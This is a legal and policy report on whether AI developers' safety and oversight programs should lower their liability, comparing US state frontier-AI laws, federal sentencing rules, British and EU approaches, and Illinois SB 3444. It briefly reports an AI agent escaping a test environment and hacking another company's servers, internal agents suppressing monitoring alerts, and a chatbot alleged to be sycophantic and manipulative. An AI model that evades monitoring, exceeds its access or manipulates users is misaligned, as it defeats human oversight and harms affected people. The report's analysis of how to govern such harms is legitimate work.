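# Should documented oversight programs reduce AI developers' liability for harms?

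## What oversight programs are, and how liability for AI harm works

US corporate law often reduces a company's penalty for wrongdoing if the company ran a credible program to prevent it. The largest AI developers now run programs that look similar. They publish safety plans, test their models for dangerous abilities, monitor how the models behave and sometimes let outsiders check the work. Legislators and legal scholars disagree about whether these programs should similarly reduce developers' liability when an AI system causes harm anyway.

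In this report, an *oversight program* is the written rules, tests, monitoring, staff and records a developer uses to try to prevent its AI systems from causing harm. A *liability credit* is any legal rule that leaves a company better off after a harm because it had such a program. Proposals vary widely in how much credit they would give. Some would reduce fines without affecting victims' claims. The Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect developers from lawsuits if they publish their safety plans, and the California bill SB 813 would protect developers whose programs outsiders have verified. Opponents of all these proposals would rely on ordinary liability law.

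In July 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a testing environment that should have been isolated. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced the incident itself. The company already had a *safety framework*, the public document in which a frontier developer (one working on the most advanced models) sets out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them.

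California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. As Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. He calls the result a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

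OpenAI's spokesperson replied with a list of oversight measures: technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. The spokesperson said these came after the hack, so they are weak evidence of how careful the company was before it. Bonta relies on OpenAI's documents too. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

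If Bonta proves his case, it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework, tests and reports should affect the whole outcome, only the size of a payment, or nothing. That depends largely on who would receive the money and whether being careful is a defense.

### What an oversight program contains

California's SB 53, the earliest of three state laws on frontier AI, lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must cover (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA). They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, review before release, the use of outside assessors, security, incident response and internal governance. Another item is the risk from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's own oversight.

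The parts of an oversight program work in sequence. The developer first sets a threshold, such as the ability to give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. Before release, staff test the model for such abilities, in what are called *evaluations*, and may bring in outside testers. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds mitigations, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's *weights* (the numerical parameters that training adjusts, which a thief would need to copy). A named officer or a committee reviews the results and decides whether to release the model. The developer then monitors the model and reports to the authorities when something goes wrong, and outside auditors check whether the developer did what it promised.

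Most of these steps leave a document. The framework is public, evaluations produce results that the developer summarizes at release, monitoring produces logs, and incidents and audits produce reports. But some of what a court would most like to know leaves little or no trace, such as whether the responsible officer could really have stopped a launch, how seriously people in a meeting took a worrying result, and which tests nobody thought to run. A program can therefore look complete in its records and still be *paper compliance*, meaning that it exists in documents but has little effect on what the company does.

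The file also shows what the developer knew. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on behalf of teenagers and adults allegedly harmed by chatbots. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that the company released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* similarly alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it. A working oversight program should produce internal warnings, but they help the developer in court only if somebody acted on them.

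### Who gets the money, and whether care is a defense

Suppose an AI agent that a dentist uses for bookkeeping deletes the practice's patient records, and restoring them costs $200,000. *Compensation* is money that a defendant pays to the people it harmed, to make good their loss. Here it is the $200,000, and the dentist gets it. A *penalty* is a criminal fine, a civil penalty or punitive damages, and its purpose is to punish and deter. If the state fines the developer $1 million for concealing the fault from regulators, the dentist sees none of that. (Punitive damages are an awkward member of the group, since they usually go to the plaintiff, but they exist to punish.)

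A credit against the fine and a credit against the compensation affect different people. Halving the fine means the state collects $500,000 less, while halving the compensation means that a dentist who had no say in how the developer tested its agent receives $100,000 less. Someone can consistently favor the first and oppose the second, so a proposal to "reduce liability" is hard to judge until its sponsor specifies which it would reduce. California's demands against OpenAI don't fit neatly into either category. An order to change business practices isn't a payment, and the amount of profit a company must surrender depends on what it gained, regardless of what anyone else lost.

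Whether care is a defense depends on the kind of liability. Under *negligence*, a developer is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The dentist would have to prove, for example, that the developer skipped a test for destructive commands that a careful developer would have run. Under *strict liability*, the developer is liable however careful it was. In the textbook example, a contractor whose blasting cracks a neighbor's wall pays for the damage even if the crew laid every charge correctly. If strict liability applied to AI agents, the dentist would need to show that the agent destroyed the records and what that cost, and the developer's test logs would be irrelevant.

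American product liability law combines strict liability and negligence. A maker is strictly liable for an item that left the factory with a flaw, while a claim about a bad design often depends on whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have not settled how far to treat AI models as products.

A credit for an oversight program therefore has different effects under negligence and strict liability. In a negligence case, the program is already relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care. An extra credit matters only if the developer would otherwise have lost, or would have won only after years of expensive litigation. Opponents of credits tend to have the first situation in mind, and supporters the second. Under strict liability, a credit against compensation would make the developer's care relevant under a rule designed to disregard it.

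### Forms a credit can take

Liability credits range from very weak to very strong. To compare them, suppose an AI agent's error costs a hospital $10 million, the hospital sues the developer, and the state separately seeks a $1 million penalty.

1. Evidence of care. The developer shows the court its framework and test results, and the judge or jury gives them whatever weight they deserve. Negligence law allows this now.
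2. A lower penalty. The state's $1 million becomes, say, $400,000. The hospital's claim stays as it was.
3. A rebuttable presumption, which is something a court takes as true until the other side proves otherwise. The court would start from the position that the developer took reasonable care. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, so the strength of this form depends on how much proof the hospital needs. If it must produce "clear and convincing" evidence instead of showing that carelessness is more likely than not, many claims that would have succeeded will fail.
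4. An affirmative defense, which is a ground that defeats or limits a claim if the defendant proves it. The developer must prove that it ran the kind of program the law describes. If it can, the hospital may lose even with good evidence of a careless mistake.
5. A cap. The hospital wins but collects no more than a fixed sum. With a cap of $2 million it absorbs the other $8 million.
6. Immunity. The hospital has no claim, and the only thing left for a court to examine is whether the developer met the conditions for protection.

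The order of the third and fourth is arguable. A presumption spares the developer from having to prove some things but lets the claim continue, whereas the developer must prove a defense, which can then end the case. Legislators also use the term *safe harbor* for a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. The term could describe several of the stronger forms, and how much protection a safe harbor gives depends on its conditions as well as its form. For example, immunity for a developer that passed a strict inspection might weaken victims' claims less than a presumption that anyone can get by posting a document.

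### What three states now require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but none of them reduces developers' liability for private claims. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without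 meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
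| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breach of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
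| New right for private parties to sue | Only employees, over retaliation | None | None |
| Limit on claims under other law | None | None | None |

Under California's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois use almost the same grounds, and Illinois adds failure to obtain an audit. In all three states, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, and none of the texts lists a good oversight program as a reason to lower it. The closest provision is an exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

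A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it, so a credit against these fines would be worth little. The larger potential liability comes from private claims and from suits under older laws, such as California's public nuisance action.

Earlier versions of New York's law were much stricter. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, then signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate also required yearly audits, test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and protocols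 specific enough for an outsider to check, and it prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, contains none of those provisions. They would have given courts more evidence for deciding whether an oversight program was real.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, but the audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than that description suggests. The auditor examines whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, describes material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the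 developer has designated and empowered senior people to run them. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a mediocre framework. The conditions on independence are fairly strict. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor gets access to unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

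The reporting duties have short deadlines but limited scope. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Boone's account of the Hugging Face hack mentions no injuries or billion-dollar loss, so the hack probably falls outside those three. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that suppressed OpenAI's monitoring alerts come closer to meeting that definition. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so an injured person might learn of a report only through a lawsuit.

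The three texts use almost identical wording on private claims. The duties they impose add to those under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." New York and Illinois state explicitly that their acts create no private right of action. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, but employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. Only New York adds that a developer may still argue that some other person or factor was responsible for a harm. This preserves an ordinary defense that does not depend on the quality of the developer's program.

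Compliance can still matter in a private case, because American courts generally treat following a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. A hospital that sued a developer in Chicago in 2029 could not sue for a breach of SB 315 itself, so it would have to rely on ordinary Illinois negligence and product liability law. It could read the published version of the auditor's report and ask the court for access to the rest. The developer would also want the jury to see the report if it was favorable.

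## Lower penalties for credible programs: the model from corporate law

Since 1991, federal judges who sentence companies for crimes have been instructed to reduce the penalty for a company with a good oversight program. Judges who fine AI developers under the California, New York or Illinois act have no such instruction. The most modest proposal for AI would copy the federal approach. A developer that had run a credible program before a harm occurred would pay a smaller penalty, but it would still owe the people it harmed the same compensation.

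Part of the case for lower penalties is about blame. Suppose two developers' AI agents each destroy $10 million worth of records at a different hospital. One developer had spent months testing for destructive commands but missed an unusual one, while the other had ignored its own engineers' warnings. Most people would want to punish the second developer more heavily. But the hospitals lost the same amount, and it's hard to see why either should receive less compensation.

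A discount also offsets some of the legal risk a company takes when it looks for problems. Regulators can't see much of what happens inside an AI company, so they depend on its staff to look for problems and report them. But whatever the staff write down may turn up in court, as the alleged warnings about GPT-4o may. The law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in the 1990s that punishing companies for the crimes they uncover can discourage them from looking.

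Mistakes also do less damage under this approach than under a broader credit. If a developer fools a judge with a program that exists only on paper, the government collects too small a fine and other developers may learn that such a program is enough, but the hospital still gets its $10 million.

### How federal judges calculate a company's fine

Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if managers had forbidden them. This is *vicarious liability*, or liability for someone else's actions. It can look harsh when a salesperson pays a bribe a week after anti-bribery training. A compliance program can lower the fine but doesn't make the company innocent. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) contains the rules for this reduction. Federal judges must consult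 the manual but, since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, need not follow it.

A convicted company must normally repay identifiable victims in full, and its payments go to them before they go toward the fine. If it can't afford both, the judge must reduce the fine. The introduction to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* explains that money spent on repairing harm shouldn't count as punishment. For the same reason, a company generally can't get a lower fine just because it must also compensate its victims.

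For many offenses, a judge can make an exception and not order restitution if there are too many victims to make it practicable, or if working out each victim's losses would drag out the sentencing. A case in which an AI agent damaged records at thousands of businesses might easily meet either condition, and those businesses would then have to bring their own lawsuits.

Next, the judge decides whether the company had an effective compliance and ethics program when the crime took place. The minimum requirements are:

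1. The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board understands and oversees the program, a senior manager is responsible for it, and the people who run it have adequate resources, authority and access to the board.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal activity or similar misconduct out of positions of substantial authority.
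4. Directors, managers, employees and, where appropriate, outside agents receive training.
5. The company monitors and audits its operations, evaluates the program periodically and gives staff a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. Managers back the program with incentives and discipline.
7. After detecting a crime, the company responds appropriately and acts to prevent another, changing the program if necessary.

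The company must also reassess its risks periodically. A program can qualify even though it failed to prevent the crime in question, since otherwise no convicted company could qualify. But a repeat of similar misconduct raises doubts about the program, and falling short of industry practice or government regulation counts against the company. If the same standard applied to AI, skipping tests that competitors ran would count against a developer.

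Most of these requirements have a counterpart in an AI oversight program. Monitoring, auditing, a responsible executive and a protected way for staff to report concerns all carry over easily. Incentives are harder to judge from the records, because a developer could produce every document a judge might ask for and still pay its engineers bonuses for launching on time.

The judge then sets a *base fine*, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that ranks offenses by seriousness, the company's gain from the crime, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Losses caused by mere carelessness don't raise the base fine, however large they are. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised the table's top figure from $150 million to $200 million to account for inflation, effective for offenses committed from November 1, 2026.

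Finally, the judge works out a *culpability score*, which starts at 5 for every company. The judge adds points if managers took part in the crime or tolerated it (up to 5 points in a company with at least 5,000 employees), and for recent similar offenses, violating a court order or obstructing the investigation. An effective program takes off 3 points. Accepting responsibility takes off 1 point, or 2 if the company also cooperated fully, or 5 if it did both and reported the crime promptly, before the authorities were about to learn of it.

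Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. The judge multiplies the base fine by both to get a range. With a base fine of $100 million, the results look like this:

| Situation | Score | Multipliers | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program, no cooperation | 5 | 1.00–2.00 | $100–200 million |
| Effective program, no cooperation | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $40–80 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation, responsibility accepted | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $5–20 million |
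| No program, but prompt self-report, full cooperation, responsibility accepted | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $5–20 million |
| No program, and a top executive of a company with 5,000 employees took part | 10 | 2.00–4.00 | $200–400 million |

The multipliers aren't among the figures changed by the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), so the example holds for new offenses too.

In this example an effective program cuts the range by 60 percent. If other factors had already pushed the company's score to 10, the same 3 points would cut the range by only 30 percent. Prompt self-reporting lowers the score more than a program does. A company with no program that reports its own crime gets the same range as a company with a good program that cooperates once investigators arrive. But a company that doesn't monitor its staff will seldom find a crime early enough to report it first.

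### How a company loses the reduction

A company with an effective program still loses the 3 points if it learned of the crime and then unreasonably delayed telling the authorities, although it may take a reasonable time to investigate internally. It normally loses them too if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. If a less senior manager with real discretion, such as a plant manager, was involved, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

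The rules on managers have a narrow exception. The head of the program must report directly to the board, the program must have caught the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company must have reported the crime promptly, and nobody running the program can have been involved. If the company doesn't meet these conditions, the judge may still consider a partly successful program when choosing a fine within the range.

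The rule on senior executives would matter a great deal at an AI company, where they tend to decide whether to release a model. If a chief executive overrode the safety team and launched a model the team had judged dangerous, the developer would normally get no credit under an equivalent rule for AI, however good its tests and records were. The people suing OpenAI over GPT-4o allege that something like this happened there. A legislator who copied the 3-point reduction without the exclusions would omit much of what justifies it.

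The formula also applies only to listed crimes such as fraud, bribery and price-fixing. For environmental crimes, judges use general sentencing law instead, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. This weakens the comparison with AI, since an AI accident looks more like a chemical spill than a bribe. In fiscal year 2025, judges applied the fine guidelines in 32.7 percent of the 110 organizational cases reported to the Commission. They have almost never granted the 3-point reduction.

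### What prosecutors offer companies that report themselves

Many large companies never reach sentencing, because they settle with prosecutors first. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a policy on corporate crime that the law firm Davis Polk describes as the first to apply across the department. It covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust cases, which have their own leniency program.

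Under the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as widespread or especially serious misconduct or repeat offending. Prosecutors may still decline to charge in those cases. A company that avoids charges under the policy pays no fine, but it must give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate the victims.

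A company that cooperated and fixed the problem but doesn't qualify for this usually gets a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on charges as long as the company keeps its promises. The agreement lasts less than three years, the company doesn't have to accept an outside monitor, and its fine is 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the sentencing range. If the low end is $100 million, the company pays $25–50 million. If an effective program had already reduced the low end to $40 million, it pays $10–20 million. In the remaining cases, prosecutors decide what to demand.

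An oversight program helps at several points in this process. Monitoring uncovers the misconduct, fixing the problem normally includes repairing the program, and prosecutors have a published test of whether a program is effective.

If the policy were copied for AI, developers' disclosures might not count as "voluntary." McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* explains that a company can miss out on the best treatment if prosecutors already knew about the misconduct, if it waited too long, or if it already had a duty to disclose. California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January. If prosecutors treated those requirements as a duty to disclose, a developer that reported on time could get the non-prosecution agreement but not the promise of no charges. It isn't clear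 that they would, because reporting an incident to a state agency is different from reporting a crime to the Justice Department.

Legislators writing a version for AI would have to settle this themselves. They could give most of the credit for reports that the law doesn't require, such as one about an AI agent that got past its controls but did no damage. Regulators may need these reports most, and a developer could otherwise keep quiet about such incidents at little risk.

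### Britain's complete defense

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if a person associated with it, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, pays a bribe to win or keep business for it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone senior knew. But the company has a complete defense, rather than just a lower penalty, if it can show it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery.

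Parliament used the same design for fraud in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The offense took effect on September 1, 2025, and applies only to large organizations, those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The person committing the fraud must have intended to benefit the organization or its clients. The organization escapes conviction if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The fine for both offenses has no upper limit.

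Government guidance on the two offenses lists much the same elements as the American requirements: commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication and training, and regular review. But an American company with an effective program and a base fine of $100 million still faces a fine of at least $40 million unless it also cooperates, while a British company with adequate procedures isn't guilty. If the British company's procedures fall just short, it is guilty, although the judge can still take its efforts into account when setting the fine.

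A clear advantage of the British approach for AI is that the developer has to prove its procedures were good enough. This makes sense because the developer holds the test results, logs and meeting minutes. But the approach also has a disadvantage for victims, because the criminal court can't order an acquitted company to compensate them. They can still bring a civil claim, but they have to find the money and evidence to pursue it.

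### The Texas defense

Texas has the clearest example of this model in American AI law. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits companies from building or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, including unlawful discrimination, producing child sexual abuse material, and encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation within that time, documents the fix and makes any necessary changes to its policies, the attorney general cannot sue.

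Otherwise the penalty is $10,000–12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000–200,000 for one it couldn't, plus up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The court starts from a rebuttable presumption that the company used reasonable care.

The company also has a complete defense if it discovered the violation itself through reports from users or business partners, through testing (including *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave), or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework or another recognized framework. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards.

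Following NIST's guidance is therefore not a defense by itself. A developer that followed it fully but first learned of a violation from the attorney general would have to rely on the 60 days to fix it, while a developer whose testers found the violation could use the defense without following any framework. As worded, the defense requires only that the company discovered the problem, not that it repaired the system or told anyone. Texas therefore offers companies more than federal sentencing does, and on easier terms. A federal judge would refuse even a reduced penalty to a company that knew of a crime and did nothing about it.

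The presumption of reasonable care has little effect because the main prohibitions on private companies depend on intent, so a developer that was only careless hasn't violated them. The defense works best when one group of employees built something for a forbidden purpose and their colleagues caught it. Corporate criminal law is meant for that situation, which is very different from an agent breaking into another company's servers when nobody told it to.

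TRAIGA doesn't change victims' ability to seek compensation. Private parties can't sue under it, and its defense applies only to suits brought by the attorney general. A person hurt by an AI system in Texas can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### What Colorado dropped

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original act would have required developers of high-risk AI systems, and *deployers* (businesses that use these systems to make decisions about people), to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a deployer could have shown that care by maintaining a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework.

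A company that carried out the act's duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. It would also have had an affirmative defense if it found a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. This defense was stricter than the Texas one because it required all three. It was probably the closest any state came to applying the model from corporate law to AI.

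Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the original act was due to start. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so no court will test its presumption or its defense. The new law starts on January 1, 2027. It mostly requires companies to tell people when automated systems influence decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters, and to let them ask for human review.

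The duty of care, the required risk programs, and the affirmative defenses are all gone. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defenses matters less than it appears. That seems fair, because without a duty of care a company has less to defend itself against.

Instead of the defenses, companies get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the attorney general to send this notice whenever a fix seems possible, but allows skipping it for companies that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. If a violation comes to light during a lawsuit, the judge may lower the penalty if the company fixes it promptly. The notice rules expire on January 1, 2030. Complying with the act is not a defense under any other law, and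 existing claims, including product liability claims, remain available.

So Colorado still gives a credit, but for fixing a problem after the state has pointed it out. A developer that never tested its system can earn the credit as easily as one that tested constantly. That may be a reasonable way to handle missing notices and badly worded disclosures, but it would do little to encourage testing that might prevent an AI agent from destroying a hospital's records.

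### Fines under the EU AI Act

Much more money is at stake in the European Union. Its AI Act has separate fining rules for AI systems in general (Article 99) and for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT (Article 101).

National authorities impose most fines under Article 99. When setting the amount, they must consider how responsible the company was, given the technical and organizational measures it had taken. They also consider whether it acted intentionally or negligently, how well it cooperated, whether it reported the violation itself, and what it did to reduce the harm. An oversight program is relevant to several of these factors. But the article has no equivalent of the 3 points, so a company can't calculate in advance how much its program would reduce a fine.

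Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm CMS notes that the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Such a company could use a good program as evidence that it wasn't negligent and, if the Commission disagreed, as grounds for a lower fine.

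The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a provider made in a code of practice. These codes are voluntary, and providers may rely on them to show that they comply with the Act, as the law firm Jones Day explains. The code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks providers of the most advanced models to write and follow a safety framework.

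It's less clear whether a commitment should lower or raise a fine. The article refers to commitments that the provider "made" and doesn't mention whether it kept them. On a generous reading, a provider could earn a lower fine just by signing. But the Commission could equally treat a broken commitment as grounds for a higher fine, since the provider had identified the danger and promised to deal with it. A discount for signing alone would reward paper compliance, so the Commission would do better to consider what the provider did after signing.

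The two articles cover only penalties. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, judges should also order repayment to victims, but in Europe victims must claim compensation under other EU and national laws.

### When there is no wrongdoer

Corporate criminal law assumes that a person did something wrong. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's rules define an agent as "any individual" authorized to act for the organization, such as a director, employee or contractor. An AI agent isn't an individual in that sense, nor is it a "person associated with" a company under the British offenses.

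If an OpenAI employee had carried out the Hugging Face hack, using stolen credentials to break into another company's servers for OpenAI's benefit, prosecutors could have charged the employee and probably the company. Because an AI agent did it, they would have to find a human with the necessary intent. There may not be one, in which case there would be no crime and no sentence for an oversight program to reduce.

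An opponent of the credit can also argue that the discount seems fair in a bribery case partly because the employee betrayed the company. An AI developer, by contrast, trained the model, chose the tests and decided what the model could access. If the model then does damage, the better comparison may be a car with bad brakes, and few people would favor leniency for the carmaker because it had a detailed quality manual.

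The requirements for an effective program are also designed for people, who respond to training, bonuses and the threat of losing their jobs. A developer might meet every requirement and have well-behaved staff but still have little control over its model.

Supporters of lower penalties have a good answer to part of this. A company can be liable for its employees' crimes without proof that its executives did anything wrong. That liability gives executives a reason to control what happens in the company's name, and the lower penalty rewards them for trying. The people who run an AI developer face similar choices, such as how much to spend on testing, which credentials to give an agent and whether to act on a warning. An AI agent also resembles an employee in some relevant ways. The company assigns its work, profits from it and supervises it, and sometimes finds it evading supervision, as OpenAI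 found when its internal agents suppressed monitoring alerts.

Legislators could also solve the problem of the missing wrongdoer by adapting the British design. They could make it a violation for a developer to fail to prevent a specified event, such as one of its agents breaking into an outside computer system, without requiring proof of what the agent intended. Developers with reasonable procedures could receive a defense or a reduced penalty.

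Even if the law treats AI as a product, a court can award punitive damages against a manufacturer that consciously disregarded a danger, and a record of serious testing is an obvious argument against such an award. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning for job discrimination in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999). An employer that made good-faith efforts to obey the law doesn't owe punitive damages for a manager's decision that went against those efforts, though it may still owe compensation.

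The analogy is therefore close enough to justify some discount, but probably not the same one. A developer can run a model through thousands of tests before release, restrict its access and read its logs, which no employer could do with a salesperson. When a model causes a harm that ordinary testing would have revealed, the failure is stronger evidence against the oversight program than one employee's bribe would be. But models sometimes behave in ways that nobody in the field anticipated, and a developer that searched carefully and was still surprised deserves more leniency.

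The state laws on frontier AI pose another difficulty because several of the violations they punish are failures of the oversight program, such as not following the published framework or making false statements about risks. A developer fined for ignoring its framework would be asking for a lower penalty because it had that framework. A reduction could still make sense for an isolated lapse, since federal judges accept that a generally effective program can fail once, but not if the developer ignored the framework whenever it was inconvenient.

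Current state fines are also a problem because they are so small. A 60 percent cut in California's maximum would save a developer only $600,000. The same cut would save $18 million under the $30 million maximum that New York dropped, and €360 million for the European company with €20 billion in turnover. State legislators who want to reward good programs with lower penalties may have to raise them first.

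## Protection from lawsuits for developers that publish their safety plans

A smaller fine wouldn't help a developer much if it also faced thousands of private claims after a disaster. Some legislators therefore want to shield developers from open-ended lawsuits over unintended harm, provided they publish the safety information the law specifies and don't act recklessly.

One reason supporters give for this protection is legal certainty. Courts are still working out whether AI models count as products and what a careful developer has to do, and the answers may differ from state to state. According to the findings in U.S. Congress' *S. 2081* (2025), a federal bill that would protect some developers, this uncertainty is slowing the adoption of useful AI in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

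Supporters also see disclosure as a fair exchange for protection. The public learns how a developer tests its models and what it does about the dangers it finds, and the protection gives the developer a reason to share this information. VentureBeat described the federal bill as requiring transparency in return for limited liability.

Another argument is about misuse. If a terrorist follows a chatbot's advice to make a nerve agent, the terrorist is the obvious wrongdoer, and it may seem unfair to make the developer pay for an attack it never wanted. The last argument, made in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that a patchwork of state rules would make the United States less competitive. The framework asks Congress for one light national standard.

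### What SB 3444 would protect

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would protect developers only from liability for a "critical harm," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

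The argument about misuse fits the weapons cases but not the others. If an AI agent shut down a power grid without anyone telling it to, there would be no terrorist to blame. The only people who could have prevented it might be the developer and the business using the agent.

A developer loses the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason, whereas a developer can be negligent without knowing about the risk. Suppose a model helps a small group make a pathogen that kills 300 people, and the developer never tested for that ability although its competitors did. Under ordinary law, the victims' families could argue that the developer was negligent. Under SB 3444, proving negligence wouldn't be enough. The families would have a much better case if the developer had run the test, seen an alarming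 result and released the model anyway, so the developer could be safer in court for not having tested.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. She also expected intent to be very hard to prove where AI is involved (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The bill doesn't specify whether victims must prove recklessness or the developer must disprove it, which could decide many cases.

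### What a developer would have to do

To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol and, when it releases the model, a transparency report. The protocol covers most of the same topics as the framework California already requires, including the use of outside assessors and monitoring after release. The transparency report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks. The developer can redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

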